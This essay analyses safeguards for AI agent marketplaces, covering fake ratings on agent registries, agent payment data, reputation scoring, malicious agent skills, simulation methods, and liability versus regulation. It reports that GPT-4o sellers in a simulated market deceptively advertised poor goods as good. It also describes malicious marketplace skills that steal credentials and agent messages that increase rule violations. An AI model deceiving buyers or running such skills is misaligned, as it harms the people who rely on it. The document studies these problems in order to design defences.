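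Let *g* be the extra income an agent earns if callers believe it is reliable. Suppose that proving its reliability costs a good agent *a*, and that faking the same proof costs a bad agent *a* + *c*. Good agents will prove themselves and bad ones won't bother when

*a* ≤ *g* < *a* + *c*

If a good name is worth $10, a test that costs good agents $2 and bad agents $12 separates the two. Bad agents will fake the test if it costs them only $7, and good agents won't take it if it costs them $11. Where proof costs a good agent nothing, the condition reduces to *c* > *g*, meaning that agents are honest only if overclaiming costs them more (*c*) than it gains them (*g*). Lost future business counts towards *c*, so reputation alone can be enough to keep agents honest where they are patient and callers often catch bad work.

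Mittal also ran a small simulation in which reliable agents succeeded 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Half of the agents were investing in reliability at the start. Almost all of these stopped within a few rounds when there was no trust layer, but with one, the share investing rose to 58%, and callers could find those agents. The simulation used no language models, and its agents followed the incentives in the theory, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

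Reliability matters more when agents hire other agents. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right about 61% of the time. For a chain of five, Mittal estimates that the final answer is right about 5% of the time with the unreliable agents and more than 80% of the time with the trust layer.

That second figure combines two improvements. Five reliable agents would get the answer right about 66% of the time, and checks that catch half of the remaining errors at each step would raise this to about 82%. With the same checks, five unreliable agents would get it right only 28% of the time. The calculation counts every caught error as fixed and leaves out the cost of the checks, so a long chain would gain less in practice.

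Unlike a flat tax, warrants, seller-funded refunds and well-designed tests all put most of their cost on cheats. The table applies four safeguards to the $8 item from TruthMarketTwin, assuming 10% annual interest on deposits. Cheating on this item gains an extra $2, so a safeguard deters it only if the last column exceeds the middle one by more than $2.

| Safeguard | Average cost to honest seller | Average cost to cheat |
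|---|---|---|
| 10% tax | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| $8 warrant for a week, half of false claims proved | $0.02 | $4.02 |
| The same, with 5% of honest sellers wrongly penalised | $0.42 | $4.02 |
| $8 warrant for a week, a tenth of false claims proved | $0.02 | $0.82 |

A warrant loses this advantage when cheating is hard to prove. If buyers can prove only a tenth of false claims, the warrant would need to be $20. A market for code audits might require holding that money for six months, which would cost an honest seller $1 on every sale, or a quarter of its profit.

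## How large is the threat in live agent markets?

Whether a warrant or other safeguard pays for itself depends on how often traders cheat and how much each fraud costs. Studies from 2026 found hundreds of malicious listings, false ratings that can cost less than a cent, and typical payments between agents of about one cent. They didn't measure how much money traders lose to fraud, so nobody can yet calculate a reliable break-even threat level for a live market.

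### Fake reviewers

The most detailed evidence comes from ERC-8004, the open registry standard described earlier. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers the registries on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May. By then, owners had registered 173,473 agents. Most of these weren't offering services. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

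Owners can get around the ban on rating their own agents by using other accounts. To find such accounts, the researchers traced each reviewer account's first funds back to their source. When several accounts shared a source, the researchers flagged them as a likely Sybil group. They then recalculated every agent's score without those accounts' ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
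| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect on the scores of agents with other ratings | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

A shared source of funds doesn't prove that reviewers are working together. Strangers who bought their first tokens from the same exchange could look linked, and a careful cheat could escape notice by funding every account separately. But some groups behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who left 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that chain's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, after which all but one of the accounts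 became inactive.

The flagged ratings inflated scores only on Ethereum. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered scores, which is odd if sellers were praising themselves. Much of this activity may come from software that rates agents in bulk, perhaps to make a registry look busy.

The flagged ratings are therefore poor evidence of how many sellers cheat their customers, but better evidence about *r*, the share of bad trades that reputation stops. Seven in eight rated agents on Base had no rating from an apparently independent reviewer, so published ratings there can't be stopping much fraud, though buyers' own experience might still stop some.

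These shares may also be out of date. *The Web4 Agent Economy* counted 527,270 ratings on 26 networks by 3 August, more than three times the total in May. But it found fewer ratings on BNB Smart Chain than the earlier study did, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable.

### The price of a false score

Leaving a rating costs only the network's transaction fee. The median was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. One rating is usually enough to change a score, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and the contract accepts almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, a single rating of

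(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

A cap of 100 on each rating would prevent that attack, but scores would still be easy to inflate. An agent with *n* ratings that average *m* would need *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up, to reach a target *t*. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four perfect ratings to reach 90. The median agent in the study needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

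The researchers recommend accepting ratings only from reviewers who can show they dealt with the agent. That would be a big change, because no more than 0.6% of ratings on any of the three chains came with proof of payment, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment x402 uses.

The researchers gauged what was at stake by looking at agents on Base with traceable payments. The median agent had received 70 cents, which is 259 times the cost of a false rating, and the mean was $16.74. That ratio overstates the temptation to cheat, because it counts everything the agent had earned rather than the extra business a better score would bring, and 70 cents is very little to steal anyway. The true figures may be higher, since the researchers left out payments that went through escrow or into wallets shared by several agents. But if most agents earn close to the median, an expensive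 safeguard would cost more than their whole business is worth.

### One-cent payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 million x402 payments collected from 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with an average of about 9 cents and a median of one cent. The researchers work for Circle, which runs its own agent marketplace.

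One paper puts the cost of manipulating a median reputation at $0.0027, but it takes this figure from the ERC-8004 study's results for Base, so it doesn't count as a second measurement. The paper also cites that study for a total of fewer than 4,000 ratings, although the study recorded 155,300.

Many safeguards cost too much for payments this small. Under a proposed standard called ERC-8183, the buyer's money can stay in escrow until a third party has evaluated the work. Ramji and colleagues point out that evaluators charge fees, with minimums that can be around $1, a hundred times the median payment. *AgentValve*, which limits how much buyers can lose to dishonest sellers, costs about 4 to 21 cents for a common payment. Either could make sense for a $50 job, but neither makes sense for a one-cent data request unless a bad answer could cost the buyer far more than a cent.

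### A rating that costs real money to fake

Anduin avoids a charge on each trade by calculating ratings from payments buyers have already made. Suppose a buyer regularly pays a weather service, and other customers of that service also pay a mapping service. Anduin counts those customers' payments in favour of the mapping service, and gives more weight to customers who have spent more with both.

An attacker could set up a worthless mapping service and thousands of fake customers to pay it. Those payments cost almost nothing, because the money stays with the attacker. But the fake customers count only if they also pay the genuine weather service, and the attacker can't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake provider's score can't exceed the amount the attacker has paid to genuine providers. An attacker who pays them $10 gets a score of at most 10, whether the money comes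 from one fake customer or a thousand.

The test covered 813 buyers who were about to pay an established provider for the first time. The table compares Anduin's best version with two simpler rankings. The first column of figures shows how often each method put the buyer's actual next choice at the top of the list. The other columns show how much an attacker would have to spend to get a fake provider onto all 813 lists.

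| Ranking based on | Correct first choice | Cost to be first | Cost to be in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin was about as accurate as counting shared customers, but reaching first place cost an attacker 23 times as much under Anduin. The difference falls to 11 times for a place in the top 25, which may be enough for the attacker if buyers look further down the list.

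Whether $8,259 is enough to deter an attacker depends on how quickly buyers notice a fraud. If each of the 813 buyers loses one cent and never returns, the attacker makes $8.13, and even the $358 attack loses money. But these buyers had spent a total of $41,331 in the previous 90 days, and an attacker who could divert more than a fifth of that amount before anyone noticed would profit despite Anduin. The largest buyer is a more tempting target because it had spent $12,612 and reaching the top of its list would cost only $291.

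The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, so it doesn't cover a seller that works honestly for a while and then cheats. Anduin also counts a payment as a recommendation even if the customer regretted it, and it can't help a buyer with no history.

Another problem is that few buyers come back. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day sample, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days. This weakens natural reputation too, because a buyer that never returns to the market can't punish a bad seller by switching to another. However, many of these buyers may not have been real customers.

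### How much of the trade is real?

Ramji and colleagues removed payments that accounts made to themselves, but an owner can also move money between two accounts they control. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* tries to identify these transfers by tracing where payers got their money and where it went afterwards. It covers about 137 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base in the 280 days up to 23 June 2026.

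The researchers call a payment fictitious if an account paid itself or if the money circulated in a closed group of accounts. They call it internal if payer and recipient belong to the same linked group but some money leaves the group. The remaining payments went to somebody outside any group the researchers could identify.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
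| Fictitious | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 82 cents |
| Internal | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 9 cents |
| To an outside party | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 63 cents |

One operator accounted for 23% of all payments. It gave small sums to 337 accounts, which made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own address. From there, 98% of the money went back to the account that had supplied it. This traffic costs the operator very little because the companies that process x402 payments cover the network fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 137 million payments.

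Some internal payments may reflect real business. For example, a platform that holds its customers' money could record their purchases as transfers between its own accounts. Some payments to outside parties may be fake, since the researchers can't link every account to its owner. They conclude that genuine trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million, a more than hundredfold range. The lower figure is the amount that outside payers demonstrably sent to services in a public catalogue, and the upper figure is the amount the researchers couldn't prove was fictitious.

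That range is too wide to tell how much governance the market can support. If fraud takes 5% of genuine trade, annual losses would be about $12,000 at the lower figure and $1.3 million at the upper one. A fraud team that costs $300,000 a year and prevents half the losses would be worth its cost only at the upper figure, where it would prevent about $650,000 in losses a year rather than $6,000.

The market also has fewer active sellers than it appears to. The catalogue listed 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base, but they used only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. If a safeguard had high fixed costs, few sellers could share them.

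Genuine purchases may be larger than the one-cent median payment because small internal transfers make up so much of the traffic. Payments to outside parties averaged 63 cents. AgentValve's charge would be many times a one-cent payment but only 6% to 33% of a 63-cent one, which is still a lot.

### Malicious listings and actual losses

Skill marketplaces offer better evidence of deliberate attacks. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched the files for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords, to see whether it would steal them or misbehave in other ways, and 762 candidates triggered an alert. After reviewing the alerts by hand, they confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the skills collected.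 The registries removed all 157.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 skills that hid an attack inside apparently useful software, out of 134,934 collected from three marketplaces. These figures don't give the rate of malicious skills, because people reviewed only a sample of the skills that the detector flagged. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each test run lasted at most a minute.

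During the attack on ClawHub in early 2026, one campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills, about 20% of the catalogue, according to a March report from the technology company Cisco cited in *SKILLLITE* (2026). Other investigators had counted at least 1,184 malicious skills there by early February. The 76 cases in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* are a minimum, because the researchers didn't have time to review everything their detectors flagged. So the share of malicious listings could range from a fraction of 1% in one marketplace to a fifth in another.

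The work of Liu, Chen and colleagues also gives a rough idea of how much harm false alarms would do. If all the unconfirmed candidates were honest, the pattern search wrongly flagged 4,130 skills, which is 4.2% of the honest ones and 26 for every malicious skill. Removing everything the search flagged would then do more good than harm only if the average malicious skill did more than 26 times as much harm as an honest one did good.

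Human review avoids most of those mistakes but takes time. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every one of the 762 alerts, at $50 an hour, the review would cost $38,100, or about $243 for each malicious skill it found. A single stolen access key could easily cost more than that, so the review would probably be worthwhile if people were installing these skills.

But none of these counts of malicious skills measures what victims lost, because a malicious listing does no damage until somebody installs it and the attack works. Suppose users installed each of the 157 skills ten times, one installation in five led to a theft, and the average theft cost $500. The total loss would be $157,000, but with 1,000 installations each, it would be $15.7 million. Download counts don't show which figure is closer, because attackers inflate them.

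### Many small cheats or a few large ones?

The break-even formula uses average losses, which are a good guide when many cheats act separately and each does a little damage. They are less reliable for skill marketplaces, where a few attackers can be behind most of the malicious skills. One attacker was responsible for 54% of the skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) finds that malicious skills collected from real marketplaces come mostly from a few large campaigns.

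Even without a large attacker, many AI agents might cheat at once. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of cheating each day, and each fraud costs $10. If the agents act independently, about ten cheat each day, and the daily loss almost never exceeds $250. But if they all run on the same model and share a flaw, there might be no fraud for 99 days and then 1,000 frauds on the hundredth. The average loss is $100 a day in both cases, but the second market has to survive a $10,000 loss in one day.

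Buyers would get no warning from reputation, because every agent would have a clean record until that day. Checking sellers one by one might also miss the flaw if it appeared only in unusual conditions. A market whose agents have different owners and use different models should be safer, but many owners may choose the same few models.

### Which numbers are missing?

Researchers have measured several of the costs in the break-even test, but very little of the harm.

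| Input | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Size of a payment | Median of one cent on x402, including internal transfers |
| Cost of a false rating | 0.27 to 5.5 cents on ERC-8004 registries |
| Cost of a safeguard | 4 to 21 cents a payment for AgentValve, and about $1 or more for some escrow |
| False alarms | About 4% of honest skills in one pattern search |
| Share of trades that are dishonest | Not measured; only counts of malicious listings |
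| Share of fraud that reputation stops | Not measured; probably low where most ratings are fake |
| Loss from each fraud | Not measured |
| Harm to outsiders | Not measured |
| Size of the worst cases | Not measured |

At the known costs, if 1% of payments were fraudulent and AgentValve stopped all of them, the average fraud would have to cost more than $4 to $21 for AgentValve to pay for itself. If only 0.1% were fraudulent, the average would have to exceed $40 to $210. Fraud is unlikely to cost that much when an agent buys weather data for a cent, but it could cost far more when an agent installs unfamiliar code on a company's computers.

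Marketplaces could supply some of the missing numbers by publishing their refunds, disputes and confirmed thefts. Harm to outsiders would be harder to measure, because a person whose data leaks may never find out that an agent's purchase caused it.

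## What can simulations establish about real deployments?

Most of the numbers in the break-even test aren't yet available from live markets, so much of the evidence about safeguards comes from simulations. A simulation can show that an outcome is possible, and a careful one can show what caused it inside the model. Simulations are weaker evidence that one safeguard works better than another, and very weak evidence of how much a safeguard would gain or cost in a real market.

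### Four kinds of claim

A single run can show that something is possible. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* reports that GPT-4o sellers in TruthMarketTwin, the simulated market with warrants, advertised poor goods as good ones although nobody had told them to deceive. Platforms therefore have a good reason not to assume that agents will be honest by default.

Showing that something will never happen is much harder. Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken" because their barter market survived the strongest attack they devised, but they ran that attack only once. If a market survives all of *n* runs, the Wilson bound, a standard formula, puts its true survival rate at *n*/(*n* + 3.84) or more, with 95% confidence. That minimum is 80% after 15 runs and 21% after one. More runs of the same attack also can't show that the market would survive a cleverer one.

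To find out why something happens inside a model, researchers have to change one thing and hold everything else fixed. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages between agents affect safety, did this by freezing every step before the final action, then comparing what the acting agent did with a real message, with a placebo and with the message hidden. On optional tasks, real messages raised rule violations by 16.4 percentage points compared with the placebo, and by 20.3 points compared with hiding the message. Without the placebo, the researchers would have overestimated the effect of the messages' content by about four points.

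Explanations without such a control can be wrong. In GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents share a resource that they can exhaust, agents reportedly managed the resource better when they applied the moral principle of considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) repeated the experiments and found that the improvement came mainly from numerical instructions given to the agents, not from the moral principle.

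A comparison of two safeguards can be right even in an unrealistic simulation, because many of the simulation's errors affect both equally. But researchers still have to distinguish the difference from the variation between runs. Suppose honest agents' utility in the barter market varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 100 units. To have an 80% chance of detecting the regulator's 79-unit lead over informal trust, researchers would need about 26 runs of each. They could detect mediation's 347-unit lead with about three of each.

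Simulations are least reliable for estimating how large an effect will be. TruthMarketTwin calls its results "directional evidence" and says its predictions don't depend on the particular dollar amounts chosen. Warrants helped far more in one version of its market than in the others, so a real platform can't treat any of the figures as a forecast.

### Assumptions that can decide the result

Several choices that researchers make before the first run can favour one side of the dispute.

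| Problem | Example | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The author chooses the threat level | Ng and Shen raised the share of cheats to 47% on a fixed schedule | Heavy governance if the level is too high, light if it is too low |
| Attackers don't adapt | Aiersilan and Savitt used scripted agents | Either, since scripts ignore penalties but also never learn to evade checks |
| The defenders write the attacks | Ng and Shen wrote all six versions of the saboteurs' instructions | The safeguard under attack, if the attacks are too weak |
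| Safeguards cost nothing | The mediator in the barter market charged no fee | Heavy governance |
| Runs are few | Ng and Shen ran each version once | Either, by chance |
| One model stands for all | GPT-4o played every trader in TruthMarketTwin | Either |
| Nobody counts harm to outsiders | Aiersilan and Savitt appear to leave it out of most welfare figures | Light governance |

These biases don't reliably cancel out. The barter market's free mediator makes heavy governance look better than it would in a real deployment, while the absence of outsiders who could be harmed does the same for light governance. The published results can't show which omission matters more.

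### When traders respond to the rules

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that behaviour measured under one policy is a poor guide to behaviour under another, because people change what they do when the policy changes. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any simulation that gives its agents fixed habits and then changes the rules.

Suppose a platform studies 100 cheats, each of whom makes 100 trades a month. Ninety of them cheat in 60 trades each and the other ten cheat in 30 each, for a total of 5,700 bad trades. The platform calculates that suspending everyone who cheats in more than 40% of trades would leave only 300 bad trades, a fall of 95%. But when it announces the rule, the 90 worst cheats cut back to 39 bad trades each and avoid suspension. The market still has 3,810 bad trades, a fall of 33%.

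Fixed habits can also make a safeguard look useless, as happened to the charges for outside harm in Aiersilan and Savitt's main tests.

One remedy is to let the agents learn. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simulation with two layers. In the inner layer, agents learn by trial and error how to act under the current rules. In the outer layer, another program changes the rules and learns from the agents' response. This program can search for rules that raise the agents' total gain or, as an adversary, for conditions that lower it.

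In one test, the outer program set taxes for simulated households and achieved higher welfare than the same economy had without taxes. The taxed households worked less, spent more and saved less. A model that assumed fixed working and saving habits would not have shown these changes.

Agents also need time to adapt. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers who chose how many hours to work while a planner agent revised their taxes. The workers took about 120 steps to settle after a revision. The economy reached 62% of the best achievable welfare when the planner revised taxes every eight steps, and 90% when the planner waited 128 steps. Other markets will need different amounts of time, but TruthMarketTwin's ten rounds may be too few for sellers to learn how to exploit a rule.

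The workers in that simulation had skills drawn from US Census data, which makes the spread of incomes realistic but doesn't show that a language model playing a teacher responds to a tax as a teacher would. Using adaptive agents addresses the Lucas critique only if they adapt as real traders do.

### Do simulated traders behave like people?

The evidence is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, had language models repeat a laboratory experiment in which six people forecast a price over 50 periods. The forecasts themselves moved the price. In one kind of market, high forecasts pushed the price up, as in a property boom. In the other, they pushed it down, as when farmers who expect high prices grow too much. Leaving out a small random term, the two rules were

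price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

Both markets are stable at a price of 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5 under the first rule, so forecasters have little reason to change their forecasts. Under the second rule, the price is about 50.5, so they see at once that they were wrong. People under the first rule followed trends and sometimes produced bubbles. Under the second, prices usually settled near 60 within ten periods.

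GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced this broad contrast, following trends in the first market but not in the second. In the second market, GPT-4 settled in about 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 in about 25. But the models' strategies varied less than people's, which matters for a study of fraud because a market's worst losses may come from a few unusual traders.

The result also depended on how many of its own past explanations each agent could reread, although every agent could see the full history of prices and forecasts. GPT-4's markets settled when agents could reread three or more explanations, but neither kind of market settled when they could reread only one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had human results to compare with, so they could identify the settings that worked best. A researcher testing a new safeguard for agents usually has no such benchmark, and might not notice that an arbitrary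 setting had produced the result.

Simulated negotiations give stronger grounds for doubt. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, had five agents bargain over a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority decided anything still in dispute. When the agents did not keep structured notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement. About a third of real American negotiations over regulations reach full consensus.

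Turning on the models' reasoning did not change the outcome, and none of the 135 runs with reasoning ended in agreement. Yet some of these negotiations looked realistic. In a scenario about emergency electricity cuts, DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning softened their positions in 93% of runs, and all 15 runs took different paths. A researcher who read the transcripts without checking how the negotiations ended could easily have mistaken them for human bargaining.

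Agreement was possible in this task. When agents wrote their own notes under five headings, such as concessions made and issues still open, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. Giving them a ready-made summary of similar information didn't help. Simple scripted agents that made concessions as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 runs.

Andric didn't test people on the same task, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. The parties also lost nothing by letting the authority decide, which made holding out less risky than it often is in real life. Even so, the effect of the notes shows how a small design choice could distort an estimate of governance overhead. If agents on a platform settled disputes in the same way, simulating them without notes would lead the platform to conclude that nearly every dispute needs an adjudicator, whereas simulating them with notes would put the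 share at about 22%.

### Matching the agents that people use

Simulating an agent marketplace has one advantage over simulating a human one, which is that researchers can test the same model, instructions, tools and memory that a business uses. If the simulated agent matches the deployed one, it doesn't matter whether it behaves like a person.

Evidence from people can mislead us about AI agents. In a repair market simulated by Erlei and Meub, letting buyers verify the repair they received often hurt GPT-5.1 agents. The same change had helped people, and economic theory predicts that it will double the market's total income, from 12 to 24.

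Human owners still choose the agents, write their instructions and decide whether to stay in the market. A simulation without owners can't show how many businesses would leave if a platform demanded a $20 deposit.

Simulations are also hard to keep matched to the deployed agents, because companies replace their models within months. In papers from 2026, Erlei and Meub tested GPT-5.1 and Andric tested GPT-5.2. The original GovSim study concluded that only the largest models could manage a shared resource sustainably. Silverio et al. found that newer small models could too, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

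Some findings from simulations should still hold when new models replace the ones tested. A large enough deposit makes cheating unprofitable whichever model the seller uses, and a mediator that swaps goods automatically will stop theft by any model. But how often buyers file complaints, read ratings or refuse contracts depends on the model, so researchers need to measure it again when the models change.

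### Why simulate at all?

Simulations let researchers create harmful conditions without hurting anyone. No responsible platform would deliberately make 47% of the traders in a live market cheats. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* similarly notes that ethics limit how far experiments with people can encourage deception. It adds that researchers can read the agents' reasoning, although what a model writes may not reveal what determined its choice.

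In a simulation, researchers can also change one rule at a time and keep everything else the same. A live platform might introduce deposits in the same month that it lowers its fees and attracts a large new customer, and nobody could then tell which change affected fraud.

Failure in a simulation can also be useful evidence. If a safeguard does badly when verification is perfect, cheats never change their names and the platform charges nothing, it will probably do worse in a real market. The complaints procedure in Ng and Shen's market is suspect because honest agents earned less with it than without it, even before any cheats arrived. This argument holds only if the simulation gave the safeguard a fair chance to work, which a test of fines on scripted agents does not.

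Some of this work also needs little computing power. Aiersilan and Savitt ran their main experiments on an ordinary laptop. Researchers could use scripted agents to test thousands of combinations of rules, then spend their language-model budget on the few that look promising.

### What would a decisive study look like?

A study that aimed to settle the dispute should test many threat levels and find the level at which each safeguard becomes worthwhile. Ng and Shen tested nothing between no added cheats and 18%. Estimates of the malicious share of listings in skill marketplaces run from 0.16% to about a fifth, so most of that range went untested. A better study might test 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, with separate runs for each level so that agents' growing experience doesn't hide the effect of the extra cheats.

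Attackers should have the same time and money to attack each version of the market, including the one with only informal trust. Otherwise a safeguard could look weak only because attackers tried harder to break it. They should come from a separate team and earn more when they do more damage. They should be free to take new names, build up good records before cheating, and file false complaints against honest sellers.

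The study should count fees, computation, delay and locked-up money, as well as the honest trades that each safeguard prevents. It should also report how much overhead would outweigh each safeguard's benefits, so that platforms with different overheads could use the result. *SwarmSafe-Delta* shows why a study should measure both the violations prevented and the useful work lost. The messages that increased violations on optional tasks also raised safe completion by 74.2 percentage points in control tests built around a required route. A platform that blocked all messages would prevent some violations but lose much of that useful work.

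Every important comparison needs enough runs on several models. Testing eight versions of the market at seven threat levels, with 26 runs of each combination, would take 1,456 runs per model. Andric completed about 1,150 runs, but they were much shorter than a 200-round market. Researchers could save money by running each combination a few times, then adding runs only near the break-even points.

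Researchers should also state in advance which results would prove them wrong. Ruan and Zhang's plan for their unfinished experiments is a good example. It lists 25 hypotheses with thresholds for rejecting them and specifies ten runs of each main version.

Calibrating the simulation to payment data could change the results considerably. Few of the x402 buyers came back within a month, while the honest agents in the barter market traded with one another for 200 rounds, which gave reputation far more time to work. A study should test several rates at which buyers return.

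A simulation can match real data for the wrong reason. If buyers complain about 2% of sales, perhaps 2% are dishonest and every victim complains, or 20% are dishonest and only one victim in ten complains. A safeguard that is essential in the second market could be a waste of money in the first. Researchers should therefore fit the simulation to some of the data, such as payment sizes and repeat purchases, and check whether it predicts figures they held back, such as refunds.

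The last step is a staged rollout on a live platform. The platform could apply the safeguard to a small, randomly chosen group of sellers, limit the size of their trades, and decide in advance what results would make it stop the trial. It would then compare the group's total losses and honest sales with those of other sellers, and expand the trial if the results were good.

Such a trial is feasible for common frauds. If 1% of trades are fraudulent and the safeguard halves that share, the platform needs about 4,700 trades in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 0.1% are fraudulent, it needs about 47,000 in each group. In practice it would need more, because trades by the same seller tend to be similar. Even the larger trial would probably miss the rarest disasters, so a platform worried about those would still need simulated attacks.

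## How much governance should platforms and regulators require?

Strict safeguards make the most sense when one bad trade could do great damage and nobody could hold the cheat accountable. A platform should do very little when nobody can lose more than a cent. Platforms have some reason to match safeguards to the risk without a regulator, but their interests differ from those of their users and of outsiders.

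### What a platform gains from safety

A platform that earns a fee on each trade gains when its users trust one another, but it keeps only a small part of the benefit of a safer market. Suppose a safeguard costs the platform $10,000 a month and prevents $30,000 of fraud. Buyers feel safer and spend an extra $100,000 a month, of which the platform takes 5%. The platform earns an extra $5,000 but spends $10,000, so it rejects a safeguard that saves its users three times the cost. It could raise its fee to cover the difference, but only if users notice the improvement and will pay for it.

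A marketplace has even less reason to prevent harm to outsiders, and competition can weaken that reason further. Suppose one marketplace demands proof of identity, which costs each seller $5 to provide, and a rival doesn't. If the check protects buyers, they may prefer the stricter marketplace, and sellers will follow them. If it protects only outsiders, buyers and sellers both save money by moving to the rival. Reid and colleagues describe similar pressure among companies whose agents share a limited resource. A company that tells its agents to use less of the resource loses out to companies that don't, so the limits have to apply to every company.

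A dominant platform may require too much governance. Its sellers have nowhere else to sell, so it can add to their costs without losing much business. Suppose it requires each of 200 independent sellers to buy a $5,000 audit, and the audits prevent $100,000 of fraud in total. The audits cost the sellers $1 million, but the platform still profits if it sells the audits itself, or if its own agents take over the customers of sellers who leave.

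Identity checks carry a similar risk. Reid and colleagues warn that identity systems can lock customers in to one vendor, and that a commercial operator has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has published a discussion paper on how AI agents could affect competition, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*. A regulator that suspects a platform of using safeguards against its rivals could check whether the platform's own agents must pass the same audit, and whether sellers can buy that audit from someone else.

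### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

A regulator can require safeguards before anyone trades, or it can let victims sue afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 paper by the economist Steven Shavell, compares the two. If those who cause harm have to pay for it, they will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The regulator doesn't have to know what those precautions are, which is a great advantage when firms understand their risks better than officials do. Liability also costs little when nothing goes wrong, while a rule imposes costs on everyone it covers.

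But liability works only if victims can find whoever harmed them, sue and collect the money. Suppose an operator can buy security checks that cut the yearly chance of a $50,000 data leak from 2% to 1%. The checks prevent an average of $500 of harm a year, so an operator that had to pay for every leak would buy them at any price up to $500. If the operator has only $10,000 and victims can trace a leak to it only half the time, the checks save it 1% × 0.5 × $10,000, or $50, and it won't pay more than that.

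An anonymous agent may meet none of Shavell's conditions. Its victim may know only a blockchain address. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. Even if the victim finds the operator, a lawsuit over a $10 loss isn't worth the legal fees, and the operator may have no money. In such cases, Shavell's argument favours setting rules in advance.

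A marketplace can make liability work instead of replacing it, by verifying operators so that victims can find them, offering cheap arbitration for small claims, and requiring a deposit or insurance so that there is money to collect. In the data-leak example, a $50,000 deposit would cost the operator $5,000 a year at 10% interest, ten times what the checks are worth. Insurance against the same leak should cost about $1,000 a year without the checks and $500 with them, plus the insurer's expenses. Insurance is therefore much cheaper than a deposit for rare, large losses. However, the insurer has to be able to tell whether the operator uses the checks. If every operator pays the same premium, victims get their money but operators have little reason to be careful.

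Compulsory insurance is itself a rule set in advance, but it leaves operators free to choose their own precautions. Shavell also concluded that society should generally use liability and regulation together, with the balance depending on how well each works for the particular risk.

### What governments and card networks now ask for

British guidance relies heavily on liability. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, and that they should train their agents properly. *Free agent?*, by the law firm Ashurst, notes that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, whether a person or an agent broke the rules. This gives an established company a strong reason to be careful, but it will do little to deter an anonymous trader or a company with no assets.

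The CMA works on this with three other British regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In *The Future of Agentic AI*, the DRCF argues that regulation should help innovation while protecting consumers. According to Ashurst, the paper has five levels of autonomy, from "tool" to "autonomous actor". Firms have asked for rules that specify outcomes and vary with an agent's autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). On 30 October 2026, the four regulators published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The CMA summarises the statement in *Agentic AI and consumers*.

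Rules that base an agent's governance on its autonomy should also consider how much money and data the agent can reach. An unsupervised agent that buys weather data for a cent can do less damage than a closely supervised one that handles $100,000 contracts.

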